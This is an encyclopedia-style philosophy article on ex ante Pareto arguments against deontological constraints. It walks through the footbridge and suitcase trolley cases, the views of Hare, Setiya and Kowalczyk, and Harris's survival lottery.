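# Ex Ante Pareto Arguments Against Moral Constraints Under Uncertainty

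## Moral constraints, risk and the Pareto principle

Most people believe there are things one may not do to a person, even for a very good end. Many hold, for example, that killing an innocent bystander is wrong even when the death would save several others. Philosophers call such a rule a deontic constraint, meaning a moral rule against doing a certain kind of act even when doing it would prevent more harm or more acts of the same kind. Theories that contain such rules are deontological. Their main rivals are consequentialist theories, on which the right act is the one with the best results. The best known is utilitarianism, which measures results by adding up everyone's welfare.

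Ex ante Pareto arguments are objections to deontic constraints. They start from cases where several people are in danger and nobody can yet tell who will die. In some of these cases, breaking the constraint would improve everyone's chances, including those of the person who will turn out to be the victim. A defender of the constraint then has to explain for whose sake the agent should hold back. Judith Jarvis Thomson, Caspar Hare, Johann Frick, Kieran Setiya and other philosophers have given very different answers.

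### The footbridge

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, described the case that most of this literature builds on. A trolley is running out of control toward five workmen. The agent stands on a footbridge over the track, next to a very heavy man leaning over the railing. A small shove would send him into the trolley's path, where his body would stop it, killing him but saving the five. Everyone Thomson had put the case to thought the shove impermissible. Kowalczyk (2022), in *People in Suitcases*, uses a smaller version called Transparent Footbridge, with two people on the track and one on the footbridge. It is transparent because everyone knows who is where. In the opaque version, suitcases hide the three people and nobody knows which of them would fall.

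Some deontologists think the constraint is absolute, while others, as McNaughton and Rawling explain in *Deontology*, allow breaking it when that is the only way to avoid a catastrophe. The constraint also differs from a goal of minimizing killings. If an agent can stop someone else from murdering two innocent people only by killing a third, the agent must still refuse on the absolute view, because the rule forbids each person to kill, whatever others are about to do.

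One explanation of why the shove is worse than standing by relies on the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Shoving the man kills him, while standing by lets the five die, and killing seems worse than letting die. Thomson showed that this distinction cannot fully explain the difference. In another of her cases, a bystander can throw a switch to turn the trolley away from five workmen and onto a side track, where it will hit one. Throwing the switch kills the one, while leaving it alone merely lets the five die, yet Thomson held that the bystander may throw it.

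Another answer is that the shove kills the man as a means, while the bystander at the switch kills the workman as a side effect. Thomson considered a test for this, which asks what would happen if the one person had gone out of existence just before the agent began. The bystander could still save the five by turning the trolley, so the workman's presence plays no part in the rescue, but on the footbridge nothing would be left to stop the trolley. The doctrine of double effect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) traces to Catholic theology, draws a similar line in terms of intention. It holds that one may never intend an evil such as the death of an innocent person, as an end or as a means, but may sometimes bring about a death that one merely foresees.

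Thomson doubted that the idea of using someone could explain the moral difference between turning the trolley and pushing a man off the footbridge. Suppose that the side track circles back to the main line, so that only the workman's body would keep the trolley from reaching the five from the other side. The bystander now needs the workman, but Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference. She proposed instead that toppling a person off a footbridge infringes a right of his, even if he comes to no harm, while turning a trolley onto a side track does not in itself infringe anyone's right. Ex ante Pareto arguments can leave this dispute open, because the shove is a case of doing harm, uses the man's body and, on Thomson's account, infringes his rights, so nearly all deontologists count it as forbidden.

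### Prospects

In the transparent case the agent knows what each option will do to each person, but under uncertainty the agent knows only the possible effects and their probabilities. In an invented example, two miners, Anna and Ben, are in separate chambers of a flooding mine. If the rescuer waits for the pumps, there is a 40% chance that the pumps will hold and both miners will live; otherwise both will drown. If the rescuer opens a sluice now, all the water will run into one chamber, and each chamber is equally likely to flood. One miner will then certainly drown and the other will certainly live.

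| | Both live | Only Anna lives | Only Ben lives | Both die | Anna's chance of living | Ben's chance of living |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the pumps | 40% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Open the sluice | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

A person's prospect under an option is the set of outcomes they may face, each with its probability. Anna's prospect if the rescuer opens the sluice is a 50% chance of life and a 50% chance of death. Judging options ex ante means comparing people's prospects before the uncertainty is resolved, while judging them ex post means looking at what finally happens to people. Ex ante, opening the sluice is better for both Anna and Ben, because it raises each person's chance of survival by ten percentage points. Ex post, it leaves one of them dead, and if the pumps would have held, that person would have lived had the rescuer waited.

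A decision tree shows the same case in the order in which things happen:

```
            ┌── 40% ── both live
   wait ── ○
  /         └── 60% ── both die
□
  \         ┌── 50% ── only Anna lives
   open ── ○
            └── 50% ── only Ben lives
```

The tree runs from left to right. As in Kowalczyk's trees, a square marks a choice by the agent, and a circle marks a moment when some uncertainty is resolved, with a probability on each branch. The ends on the right are the outcomes. Anna's chance of living under an option is the sum of the probabilities of the outcomes on that option's branch in which she lives.

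The order of squares and circles matters. Here the circles come after the square, so the rescuer chooses before the uncertainty is resolved. If a survey of the mine had revealed before the choice that opening the sluice would flood Ben's chamber, the circle for that discovery would stand to the left of the square, and at the square Ben would have no chance of living if the sluice opens. An option may therefore be best for everyone at one point in a tree but not at a later point, even though only people's knowledge has changed. Transparent Footbridge needs no circles, only a square with two branches.

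### The ex ante Pareto principle

Under the ex ante Pareto principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, one should choose an option whose prospect is best for everyone, if there is one. In the mine, the rescuer should therefore open the sluice. The principle does not apply when people's interests conflict. If waiting gave Anna a 60% chance and Ben a 40% chance, opening the sluice would be worse for her and better for him, and one would need another principle to choose between the options. Interests also conflict in Transparent Footbridge, since the shove takes the man on the bridge from certain survival to certain death. Ex ante Pareto can favor pushing only when people do not know their positions.

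"Best for" has to cover everything that makes a person's life go better or worse. Kowalczyk considers a committed Jehovah's Witness who needs a risky but life-saving blood transfusion. Giving the transfusion against the patient's will might seem wrong even if it affects no one else, so the case might look like a counterexample to the principle. Kowalczyk replies that losing control over one's life is itself a harm. If that loss is grave, the transfusion does not give the Witness a better prospect, but if it is slight, the doctor should go ahead.

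An option is dominated when another available option is better for at least one person and worse for no one. The options can be compared by their prospects or by their outcomes. Waiting for the pumps is dominated in prospect, because opening the sluice gives both miners a better chance. It is not dominated in outcome, because the pumps may hold, and then the miner whom the sluice would have drowned is better off for the wait. But a rescuer might also carelessly knock a lamp onto Ben's hand while waiting. That option is dominated in outcome by a careful wait, because whatever the pumps do, the only difference is Ben's burn. An option that is dominated in outcome is also dominated in prospect, but the reverse does not hold. Options dominated in outcome are much harder to defend. Someone who waits for the pumps can at least hope that things will turn out well for both miners, while nobody could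 hope to gain from the burn. Either kind of domination can also hold between sequences of choices.

Both differ from the failing decision theorists often mean by the word, which is choosing an option that is worse by the agent's own standards. A rescuer who is horrified by the thought of causing a drowning may rank waiting above opening the sluice, so waiting need not be irrational for that rescuer. Anna and Ben are the ones with a complaint, because their chances are lower than they could have been.

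### From Harsanyi to justification

The principle owes much of its fame to the economist John Harsanyi, who used a version of it as a premise in an argument for utilitarianism in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states Harsanyi's result this way: if the rankings of risky options by each person's good and by overall good obey the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and ex ante Pareto connects these rankings, then one can represent overall good as a sum of individual utilities on suitable scales.

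A deontologist can accept this and keep the constraints, because Harsanyi's theorem concerns which options are better, not which ones an agent may choose. Deontologists already think that some acts with better results are wrong. The Pareto principle about choice does threaten their view, because it requires an agent to take the option with the best prospect for everyone.

The appeal of that principle owes little to utilitarianism. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Harsanyi later called his premise, aptly, the "individualism postulate". Kowalczyk defends ex ante Pareto on the ground that an option that violates it would seem unjustifiable to the people it affects. The rescuer who waits for the pumps could not tell Anna that she must bear a greater risk for Ben's sake, because Ben's risk is greater too, nor could the rescuer tell Ben the same about Anna. This reasoning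 does not appeal to total welfare. It is close to contractualism, the view that an act must be justifiable to each person, and contractualists usually oppose utilitarianism.

Some philosophers reject the principle for reasons unrelated to killing. Greaves notes that people who value equality in itself have a principled reason to reject it. The mine case shows why, since Anna and Ben are sure to share the same fate if the rescuer waits and sure to have different fates if the sluice opens. Greaves also cites an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that we should defer to people's tastes but not to their beliefs about the facts, so agreement based on mistaken beliefs should carry little weight. This argument is weaker in footbridge cases, where everyone has the same information and uses the same probabilities. The egalitarian objection also does little to help a defender of constraints,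 because with one person on the bridge and two on the track, some live and some die whether or not the agent pushes.

### The separateness of persons

Utilitarians can welcome ex ante Pareto because they have no constraints to protect. Deontologists are in a more awkward position, since one of their most influential explanations of constraints seems to support the principle. This explanation, which Robert Nozick gave in 1974, is that constraints reflect the separateness of persons.

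Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, illustrates the idea with two examples. In the first, a parent is considering a move to the city so that a child with a painful disability can have treatment. The child would lose friends and the pleasures of the countryside, but the parent may go ahead if the child's long-term gain outweighs this loss. Now suppose there are two children, and only the one who is not disabled would bear the losses. Weighing gains against losses no longer settles the question in the same way, because one child would lose so that the other could gain. Nozick thinks utilitarians overlook this difference when they let a gain to some people make up for the sacrifice of another. In words that Kowalczyk quotes, the person sacrificed "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice".

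The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* points out that a utilitarian does not have to imagine society as one large person. A utilitarian can hold that it is rational to minimize costs wherever they fall, and that the choice within a single life is just the special case with only one life to consider. To block this reply, Nozick's argument needs the strong premise that costs and benefits balance within lives and never across them.

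But when breaking a constraint improves everyone's prospects, nobody has to balance one person's loss against another's gain. Each person exchanges a larger risk of their own death for a smaller one, so each trade takes place within a single life, as in the parent's choice for an only child. Kowalczyk concludes that Nozick's remarks suggest that constraints lapse in such cases.

This argument skips over two objections. Someone who judges ex post will dispute whether a better chance that came to nothing counts as an "overbalancing good" for the person who actually dies at the agent's hands, since that person received nothing else. A better prospect is also not the same as consent, and on Nozick's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people can waive their rights by agreement, as boxers do when they enter the ring. But consent cannot be all that matters, or a surgeon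 may never operate on an unconscious patient. Where nobody can ask the people concerned, their prospects seem to be the best guide to what they would accept.

Other deontologists never based constraints on the victim's interests. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls agent-centered theories, each person has a special responsibility to keep their own conduct free of wrongdoing. A better prospect for everyone would not justify killing, since the purpose of the constraint was never to give people good prospects. This reply is consistent, but it invites an old complaint that these theories direct agents' concern toward themselves. The complaint is hard to answer when an agent's avoidance of wrongdoing leaves everyone else involved with worse chances.

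## Three people in suitcases: pushing an unknown person off a footbridge

An agent who refuses to push the man off the footbridge can say she is refusing for his sake, not just to protect her own moral purity. Caspar Hare, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a case in which this answer is hard to give because the agent has no idea who the victim would be.

The case appears in Hare's book *The Limits of Kindness* (2013), which Harman (2015) reviewed. A captain, alone on a boat, has just saved Amy. Brian and Celia are stranded on a distant island, nobody else can save them, and the boat has too little fuel to get there. The captain could reach them only by killing Amy with a blow to the head and burning her body in the engine. Amy would die quickly and painlessly, while Brian and Celia will die slowly and in agony if nobody comes. Hare then changes the case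 so that the captain knows the passenger is Amy, Brian or Celia, and that the other two are stranded, but can't tell who is on board because the passenger is inside a gorilla suit sealed with tape that the captain can't undo.

A captain who cares about Amy now has a reason to kill the passenger. Doing so gives Amy a 1/3 chance of a quick death and a 2/3 chance of a long life, while sparing the passenger gives her a 2/3 chance of a slow death. The same goes for Brian and Celia. Hare concludes that a captain who still prefers not to kill must be acting on a self-centered desire not to do any killing.

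Hare (2016) applied the point more widely in *Should We Wish Well to All?*. Constraints sometimes tell an agent to avoid what is expectedly best for everybody, and so do some theories that value equality or give priority to the worse off. Hare thinks all these theories are mistaken. The example is now a trolley case, which Pleasant describes in *Informed Consent and the Suitcase Trolley Problem*. Six of the agent's friends are in suitcases, five on the track and one on a ledge above it.

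Kowalczyk scaled this down to three people and called it Opaque Footbridge. A, B and C are each trapped in a suitcase. Two of the suitcases lie in the path of a runaway trolley and the third is on a footbridge above. Someone has just reshuffled them, so nobody knows who is where. The agent can push a lever that topples the footbridge suitcase onto the track, where it will stop the trolley before it hits the other two.

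| In the footbridge suitcase | If the agent pushes | If the agent does not push |
|---|---|---|
| A | A dies; B and C live | A lives; B and C die |
| B | B dies; A and C live | B lives; A and C die |
| C | C dies; A and B live | C lives; A and B die |

The three rows are equally likely. A dies in one row if the agent pushes and in two if the agent does not, so pushing lowers A's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3. The same is true for B and C. With *n* people, one on the footbridge and *n* − 1 on the track, each person's risk is 1/*n* if the agent pushes and (*n* − 1)/*n* if not. For Hare's six friends, pushing lowers the risk from 5/6 to 1/6. With only two people, the risk is 1/2 either way, so nobody gains.

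The positions need not be equally likely. If A has probability *p* of being on the footbridge, A's risk of death is *p* with the push and 1 − *p* without it, so pushing is better for A whenever *p* is below 1/2. Pushing is better for everyone as long as each person is more likely to be on the track than on the footbridge.

### The argument for pushing

Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

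1. Pushing gives each person a 2/3 chance of survival, and not pushing gives each a 1/3 chance.
2. Being killed as a means is no worse for the victim than being killed by the trolley.
3. When two options can lead only to the same better outcome or the same worse one, the option with the higher chance of the better outcome is better for the person.
4. So pushing has the best prospect for everyone.
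5. One should choose an option whose prospect is best for everyone, if there is one.
6. So the agent should push.

The third step is a version of what the decision theorist Michael Resnik calls the better-chance principle. This principle is weak. It doesn't require assigning a number to the value of a life, and even a very risk-averse person can accept it, since pushing carries no danger that not pushing would avoid. The fifth step is ex ante Pareto, which ex-post deontologists reject.

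Thomson questioned the claim about ways of dying in *The Realm of Rights* (1990). In a passage that Kowalczyk quotes, she argued that it is worse to die because someone grabs you off the street and removes your organs than to die of organ failure after a long illness. But Thomas Nagel and other philosophers think that a deliberate killing is no worse for the victim than an accidental one. Kowalczyk does not need to settle this, because even if being killed as a means is bad in some way, a person who dies by accident can still be just as badly off on balance.

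Suppose survival has value 1, death under the trolley has value 0, and death as a trolley stop is worse than that by *k*. Each person's expected value is then (2 − *k*)/3 if the person on the footbridge is pushed and 1/3 if not. Pushing is better unless *k* is at least 1, which means that being used would have to add at least as much harm as the loss of life itself. The threshold rises to 4 for six people, and is *n* − 2 for *n* people. The difference between the two deaths Thomson compares is much smaller than this. In the gorilla-suit case the difference is reversed, because the captain's victim has the easier death.

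*Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, an essay on the difference between doing and allowing harm, gives a reason to think that *k* may be zero. A man called Wilfred compares a future in which a bystander starts the avalanche that crushes him with one in which a bystander could save him from the avalanche but does not. He would give up nothing he values to die in one way rather than the other, and he does not seem to be mistaken. One could reply that he has reason to care about being wronged, and that only the killer wrongs him. But this assumes that killing is wrong in a way that letting die is not, which is what Wilfred's interests were supposed to explain.

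### Would everyone agree?

Hare also appeals to consent. Suppose the agent can phone all six friends, none of whom knows which suitcase they are in. Each will ask the agent to push, so the agent will have permission from everyone, including whoever is on the ledge.

Pleasant objects that this consent is not informed. The agent could speak through the wall of the suitcase on the ledge, so that only its occupant hears. If the reply is muffled, the agent still won't learn who it is, but the occupant will know where they are and will probably refuse. Pleasant holds that when there are several ways of asking, consent is informed only if the agent chooses the one that tells the person most. Suppose a doctor has five patients who each want surgery only if its chance of success is at least 95%. One has a genetic disorder that cuts the chance from 100% to 75%, but the doctor has forgotten which. Instead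 of checking the records, the doctor tells all five that one of them has the disorder. Each works out a 95% chance and agrees. The doctor has clearly cheated the patient with the disorder.

This does weaken the phone-call argument. It does less to the argument from prospects, and Pleasant allows that Hare's main argument may survive. In the original case nobody can ask anyone anything, and Pleasant then wants the agent to imagine what each person would say on learning that they were on the ledge. Presumably they would all refuse. They would also all beg for the push on learning that they were on the track, and that is the likelier position. Pleasant's reason for ignoring this second answer is that the agent would kill only the person on the ledge, so only that person's consent matters. An ex-post deontologist will agree, but someone who is not yet convinced that killing is special has been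 given no new reason to think so. (Whether the person on the footbridge has a complaint of their own, whatever their name turns out to be, is a question for the cases of known and unknown victims.)

Harman points to a different gap, in Hare's move from what a decent person would prefer to what that person should do. A deontologist can accept the preference while denying the duty. It is ordinary to think, "I wish I could help him, but it would be morally wrong." The agent at the lever might hope that a gust of wind will topple the suitcase and still refuse to topple it. Hare finds it deeply irrational to prefer an outcome but refuse to bring it about. That seems too strong, since people often hope for things they would not bring about themselves. But the agent who hopes for the wind admits that the refusal is not for the sake of A, B or C, so the constraint needs some other basis.

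### Five positions

The argument for pushing is a problem for constraints because most people have such a firm verdict on the transparent case, where everyone knows who is in which suitcase. Kowalczyk sorts the possible responses by what they imply in each case.

| Position | Opaque Footbridge | Transparent Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Permissivism | must push | must push |
| Ex-ante deontology | must push | must not push |
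| Ex-post deontology | must not push | must not push |
| Hare's view | must push | may push or not |
| Setiya's view | may push or not | must not push |

Permissivists treat the two cases alike because they recognize no constraint to weigh against the two lives saved. Ex-post deontologists also treat the cases alike, but because they think the constraint applies in both. Kowalczyk reads Frances Kamm and Larry Alexander as holding a view of this kind.

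On the other three positions, it matters what the agent knows. For an ex-ante deontologist, opening the suitcases turns a duty to push into a duty not to. Hare and Kieran Setiya, another philosopher at MIT, both think the change is smaller. Hare holds that knowledge releases the agent from a duty to push, while Setiya (2020), in *Ignorance, Beneficence, and Rights*, holds that it removes a permission to push. Defenders of each position need to explain why knowing who is where should have this effect, when the push would kill one person and save two in any case.

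### Hare: knowing people well

Hare's explanation is that an agent who knows the people involved has incommensurable reasons. The reasons to push are neither stronger nor weaker than the reasons against, nor are they exactly as strong.

*The Limits of Kindness* gives a test that distinguishes this from a tie. Suppose a rescuer could reach either Andy or Ben in three hours, but not both, and has no preference between saving one or the other. If the two options were exactly tied, any improvement to one would make it the better option, so the rescuer should save Andy if a different route reached him half an hour sooner. Yet the rescuer may still have no preference, because the lives of two people differ in so many ways that a small gain to one does not decide between them.

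Hare thinks the same holds for A's life against the lives of B and C when the agent knows all three well. In each row of the table of outcomes, the result of pushing is incommensurable with the result of not pushing. But an agent who does not know which row is actual can still compare prospects person by person. A's life is better for A than A's death, and pushing makes A more likely to live. The agent does not need to compare A's life with B's, so the incommensurability does not prevent the comparison of prospects. Hare also uses this comparison to argue that one may help the members of a group one at a time, with a separate button for each.

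It follows that an agent in the opaque case must do something that a fully informed agent could permissibly refuse to do. Hare calls his own view Prospectism and the opposing view Deferentialism. Deferentialism allows agents to defer to the attitude they would have if they knew everything. Hare regards the choice between the two views as a difficult open problem. In the 2016 paper, he says that in such cases "it makes perfect sense to resist the judgments of your better informed self" (quoted in Kowalczyk 2020, *Persons, Populations, and Value*). The agent in the opaque case resists those judgments without having the information behind them. Cases in which the agent can learn who is where before the choice is final will test whether it also makes sense to avoid that information.

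Hare's account gives deontologists little of what they want. He says an agent faced with incommensurable reasons needs a tiebreaker, and a policy of not intervening is "as good a tiebreaker as any", but a rule that forbids killing has to do more than break ties. The account also applies equally to choices that don't involve killing. If the agent could throw a rope either to A or to B and C, the three lives would be just as hard to compare, so the agent should be just as free to save A.

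The protection disappears for people the agent barely knows. Hare's book gives what he calls a morphing argument, which Harman explains using the boat case without the gorilla suit. It starts from the world in which the captain spares Amy and lets Brian and Celia die. In the next world, the survivor is slightly more like Brian, one of the dead is slightly more like Amy, and Celia lives a little longer. Further small steps follow, each better for some people and worse for none. In the last world, Brian and Celia live long lives and the captain has killed Amy. Hare argues that a decent person prefers every world to the one before it, and that a rational person's preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers the second world to the first and the third to the second also prefers the third to the first. So a rational and decent captain kills Amy. The argument fails only if the captain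 knows a great deal about the people, because the quality of their lives is then too hard to compare for every step to count as an improvement. The captain doesn't have to love Amy for the argument to fail, since Harman says she is safe from having to be killed "if you know enough about her".

In passages that Kowalczyk quotes, Setiya objects that it would make no difference to Transparent Footbridge if the three people were perfect duplicates leading identical, solitary lives, or if the agent had just met them and knew nothing about them. Duplicates' lives don't differ in ways that could make the reasons incommensurable, so on Hare's account the agent would have to push. The same seems to follow for strangers. Hare could accept this, since the morphing argument already leads him to a similar conclusion about Amy. Thomson apparently also thought that it would matter if the people were duplicates.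 But people who believe in a constraint against killing believe that it protects strangers, so for them the objection seems decisive.

### Setiya: rights and ignorance

Setiya turns the usual argument around. Hare begins with the duty to push in the opaque case. Setiya, as Kowalczyk reports, begins with the transparent one:

1. If the agent must push in Opaque Footbridge, the agent must push in Transparent Footbridge.
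2. The agent must not push in Transparent Footbridge.
3. So it is not true that the agent must push in Opaque Footbridge.

Most deontologists will grant the second premise. Hare and ex-ante deontologists both deny the conditional, because they think the duty to push disappears when the suitcases open. The remark about duplicates suggests one way to defend the conditional. If only detailed knowledge of people's lives could cancel the duty, and such knowledge makes no moral difference, then any duty to push while the suitcases are closed remains after they open.

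Setiya thinks the agent may either push or not in the opaque case. Everyone's interest in survival counts in favor of pushing, while people's right to be free of unwanted intervention counts against it. Survival and autonomy are so difficult to balance that neither outweighs the other. Setiya therefore finds incommensurable reasons in the opaque case, whereas Hare finds them in the transparent one.

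His verdicts also lead him to a general thesis about reasons, which he calls specificity. It can be rational to respond more strongly to a fact that provides a reason than to the fact that there is such a reason. For example, a charity worker might have a sack of unopened letters and know that each contains a good reason to help its writer. Opening one and reading about a particular child's illness will probably move the worker more than knowing that the sack was full of such stories. If Setiya is right, this stronger response can be rational, though many people would call it a bias.

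The agent at the lever is in a similar position. In the opaque case, the agent knows that somebody is on the footbridge and has a claim that would forbid the push if the agent knew who the person was. If the claim had its full force merely by existing, the push would be wrong in both cases. Setiya thinks it is wrong only in the transparent case, so the claim must have less force when the agent knows only that it exists.

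However, specificity fits poorly with the conditional. If disclosure strengthens the claim of the person on the footbridge enough to make a permitted push forbidden, it is hard to see why that claim could not also defeat a duty to push. An ex-ante deontologist can accept the whole thesis and still hold that the agent must push while the suitcases are closed. Opening the suitcases also makes the claims of the two people on the track specific, so Setiya gets a prohibition only if disclosure adds more force to the victim's right than to the others' need for rescue.

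Only autonomy is left to explain why pushing is optional in the opaque case. Kowalczyk supposes that the three people are children too young to have autonomy. Then there is nothing to balance against their survival, so the agent should have to push. If the conditional holds, the agent must also push a child whom everyone can see and name, which Setiya wanted to rule out. Kowalczyk makes the same argument about coma patients. Setiya could reply that an infant has a right not to be killed that does not depend on autonomy, which is surely true. But then this right would have to explain why pushing is optional in the opaque case, for adults as well as infants, and the appeal to autonomy would be unnecessary.

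The case of close friends is less damaging to Setiya. He says that paternalistic intervention is easier to justify in the life of a relative or close friend, because relationships weaken the claims of autonomy. Kowalczyk infers that an agent might have to kill one friend to save two others, while owing more restraint to strangers. That would be a strange result, but Setiya can reply that friends still have some claim to autonomy, so the balance remains unclear for them. His remark is more awkward for him in Hare's original example, where all six people in the suitcases are the agent's friends, because it implies that the objection to pushing is weaker there than usual.

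It is also unclear whether the push is an *unwanted* intervention, since everyone would ask for it over the phone. To call it unwanted, Setiya has to appeal to what the person in the footbridge suitcase would want if they knew where they were, much as Pleasant does.

### Seeing an ear

All three positions that make knowledge matter face a further problem, because knowing who someone is comes in degrees. In the 2016 paper Hare imagines a crack in the suitcase on the footbridge, through which the agent sees "the occupant's red, fleshy ear". *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, an essay that builds on Kowalczyk's paper, adds glimpses of the person's outline and of the left side of the head. According to the essay, nothing could determine when the agent knows the person well enough for pushing to become wrong, which is a deeper problem than the line being hard to find.

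Permissivists and ex-post deontologists can ignore the ear, since they give the same verdict whether the suitcases are open or closed. Ex-ante deontologists have a better answer than the essay allows. They care whether pushing improves everyone's prospect, which it does only while each person's probability of being on the footbridge is below 1/2. If nobody recognizes the ear, all the probabilities stay at 1/3, so the agent should still push. An ear that looks like A's raises A's probability, and the constraint against pushing applies again once that probability reaches 1/2.

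This line is principled, but the verdicts near it are hard to accept. Suppose that, given the ear, A is 51% likely to be on the footbridge and B and C are each 24.5% likely. Pushing would raise A's risk of death from 49% to 51% and lower B's and C's from 75.5% to 24.5%. The ex-ante deontologist forbids pushing, to spare A a two-percentage-point increase in risk. If the ear had looked slightly less like A's, making A 49% likely to be on the footbridge, pushing would have been a duty.

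This is less of a problem for Hare, even though the example is his. Reasons can become harder to compare as the agent learns more, and the change from having to push to being allowed to is a mild one. He can say that the boundary is vague, like the boundary of adulthood. Setiya has more at stake, because on his view the change makes a permitted killing wrong. The abstract of his later chapter *Other People* (2023), on PhilPeople's *Kieran Setiya* page, suggests where he would look for the boundary. He argues there that Hare and Johann Frick rely on forms of concern that personal acquaintance makes rational and mere description does not, and he draws on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who wrote about the moral significance of meeting another person face to face. This fits his objection to Hare, since one can be acquainted with people one has just met and knows nothing about. But Setiya grants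 that it is a challenge to say what acquaintance is and why it matters, and the example of the ear shows how difficult that may be. Seeing half a face might be enough for acquaintance and seeing an ear probably isn't, but it would be odd if the width of the crack determined whether killing the person was permitted.

Identical twins raise a different problem. Suppose that A and B are twins whom nobody can tell apart, and that all three people are asleep. The lid of the footbridge suitcase falls open and the agent sees one of the twins. A and B are now equally likely to be the one in view, and C is certainly on the track. Each twin has a 1/2 risk of death whether or not the agent pushes, but pushing saves C from certain death. Not pushing is therefore dominated in prospect, because it is worse for C and better for neither twin. A strict ex-ante deontologist can still refuse to push, because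 the twins' own chances do not improve. With identical triplets, this reason for refusing is unavailable, because seeing the face does not change anyone's risk of death, which remains 1/3 if the agent pushes and 2/3 otherwise. The agent would then have to push a person lying in full view, even though a name tag on that person's coat would make the same push wrong.

Hare would require the push with or without the tag, at least if the triplets' lives were as similar as their faces. Setiya can say that the agent has now met the person and must not push, whichever triplet it is. His verdict is the most natural of the three, but it lets the other two triplets die to spare someone the agent still could not name.

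## Survival lotteries: killing under a scheme that was to everyone's advantage

In the suitcase cases, an agent comes across people who are already in danger and happens not to know who is where. A society could put itself in a similar position on purpose by adopting a rule that requires killing some of its members to save others, if it adopts the rule when nobody can tell who they will be. John Harris's *The Survival Lottery* (1975) describes such a rule.

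Harris imagines that surgeons have perfected organ transplants. Two patients, Y and Z, are dying because Y needs a heart and Z needs lungs, and the hospital has neither. They point out that one healthy person's body contains both. To stop doctors from seizing passers-by, Y and Z propose giving everyone a number. Whenever transplants could save two or more dying patients and natural deaths had not supplied the organs, a computer would pick a suitable donor at random, and doctors would kill that person. Harris suggests the scheme might save so many people that everyone would have a better chance of reaching old age.

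Harris gives no figures, but an invented town of 100,000 people can illustrate his scheme. Everyone is equally at risk at the start, and 1,000 will die of organ failure before old age. He requires each donor to save at least two people, while Singer (1977), in *Utility and the Survival Lottery*, thought one donor might save four or five.

| | Deaths from organ failure | Donors killed | Each person's risk |
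|---|---|---|---|
| No lottery | 1,000 | 0 | 1% |
| Lottery, each donor saves two | 0 | 500 | 0.5% |
| Lottery, each donor saves four | 0 | 250 | 0.25% |

If a fraction *p* of the population will suffer organ failure and each donor saves *k* of them, a standing lottery lowers everyone's risk from *p* to *p*/*k*. It can benefit even people who are healthy now, because it covers illnesses they may have later. A single draw, held on the day Y and Z fall ill, would be worse for every healthy person in town, who would run a small risk of death and get nothing for it.

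### Objections to the lottery

One objection is that people would live in fear of being selected. Harris replies that the chance of selection might be smaller than the risk of dying on the roads, which few people worry much about. In the invented town, the lottery spares each person a 0.75% risk of death when a donor saves four, so the scheme would leave people worse off only if the fear were worse than that risk.

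Harris devotes much more space to the objection that the lottery involves killing. Y and Z answer that refusing to save them is killing too, and that their opponents have to show otherwise. This is the weaker part of the case, since most people see a difference between a doctor who cuts out a healthy man's heart and one who has no heart to transplant. J. G. Hanink located the difference in intention. As Harris (1978) reports the objection, Y and Z cannot have the donor killed without seeking his death, but a doctor can fail to save Y and Z without seeking theirs. Harris had already replied in 1975 that Y and Z want only the organs and would be delighted if artificial ones would do. That seems too easy, because anyone who removes a heart could say the same. The argument from prospects needs neither reply, because the lottery gives each inhabitant of the town a better chance of survival even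 if killing is much worse than letting die.

Harris thinks the most promising objection appeals to the right of self-defense. If doctors may kill a stranger to save Y and Z, they may also kill me to save two other people, and few of us would accept a duty to let them. He finds it paradoxical to reject the scheme for this reason, since it would make each of us safer. But a right to resist matters most to the person who has already been chosen, and that person no longer benefits from the better odds.

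A more limited proposal would leave healthy people out. Y has good lungs and Z has a good heart, so a coin toss could decide which of them dies to save the other. Each would go from certain death to a 1/2 chance of survival, and nobody else would be at risk. Ex ante Pareto therefore favors the coin toss over doing nothing, even though Y and Z are already ill. Harris rejects the coin toss as discrimination because it treats the sick as a class whose lives are worth less than other people's. He says Y and Z would not be dying if the town had the full lottery. Once they are ill, a draw among the whole town is better for them than the coin toss but worse for everyone healthy, so the Pareto principle cannot settle this disagreement.

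Singer did not object to the lottery in principle, but he thought it would fail in practice because it takes away a reason to be careful. A glutton who can count on a new heart has less reason to diet, and the harm from his overeating may fall on someone else. In the invented town, if the rate of organ failure rose from 1% to 4%, the doctors would need 1,000 donors, as many people as organ failure used to kill. Any further rise would mean more deaths than before the lottery. Harris had proposed to exclude people who brought their illness on themselves. Singer replied that these people cannot be identified, since sugar, eggs, driving habits and a stressful job may all contribute. The town would have to either let the careless benefit at the expense of the careful or regulate almost every part of its members' lives.

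The same facts count against the claim that everyone gains, because people differ in their risks and many know it. Someone with only a 0.1% risk of organ failure would be worse off in a lottery that carries a 0.25% risk of selection. Singer notes that motor insurers charge higher premiums to drivers who have accidents, and the lottery could likewise give extra numbers to people at greater risk. But many of the donors selected would then have damaged organs, which would be of little use.

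### Bomber crews and redirected bombs

Kowalczyk mentions a real-life survival lottery, proposed for Allied bombers in the Second World War, which Jonathan Glover recounted in 1977. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport told what appears to be the same story, with figures. At a base in the Pacific, a flier had a 25% chance of surviving his quota of missions. Planes that carried no fuel for the return trip could carry twice as many bombs, so half as many flights would do the same damage. If the fliers drew lots, half would fly to certain death and the rest would stay on the ground, which would double each flier's chance of survival to 50%. Nobody carried out the plan, and Rapoport could not verify that anyone had proposed it.

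The figures are inconsistent. Halving the number of flights saves lives only if the chance of dying on an ordinary flight is more than 50%. But the 25% chance of survival applies to a full quota of many flights. If the quota is 25, the risk of death on each flight is about 5.4%. A hundred ordinary flights would then lose five or six crews, while the fifty one-way flights that replaced them would lose fifty.

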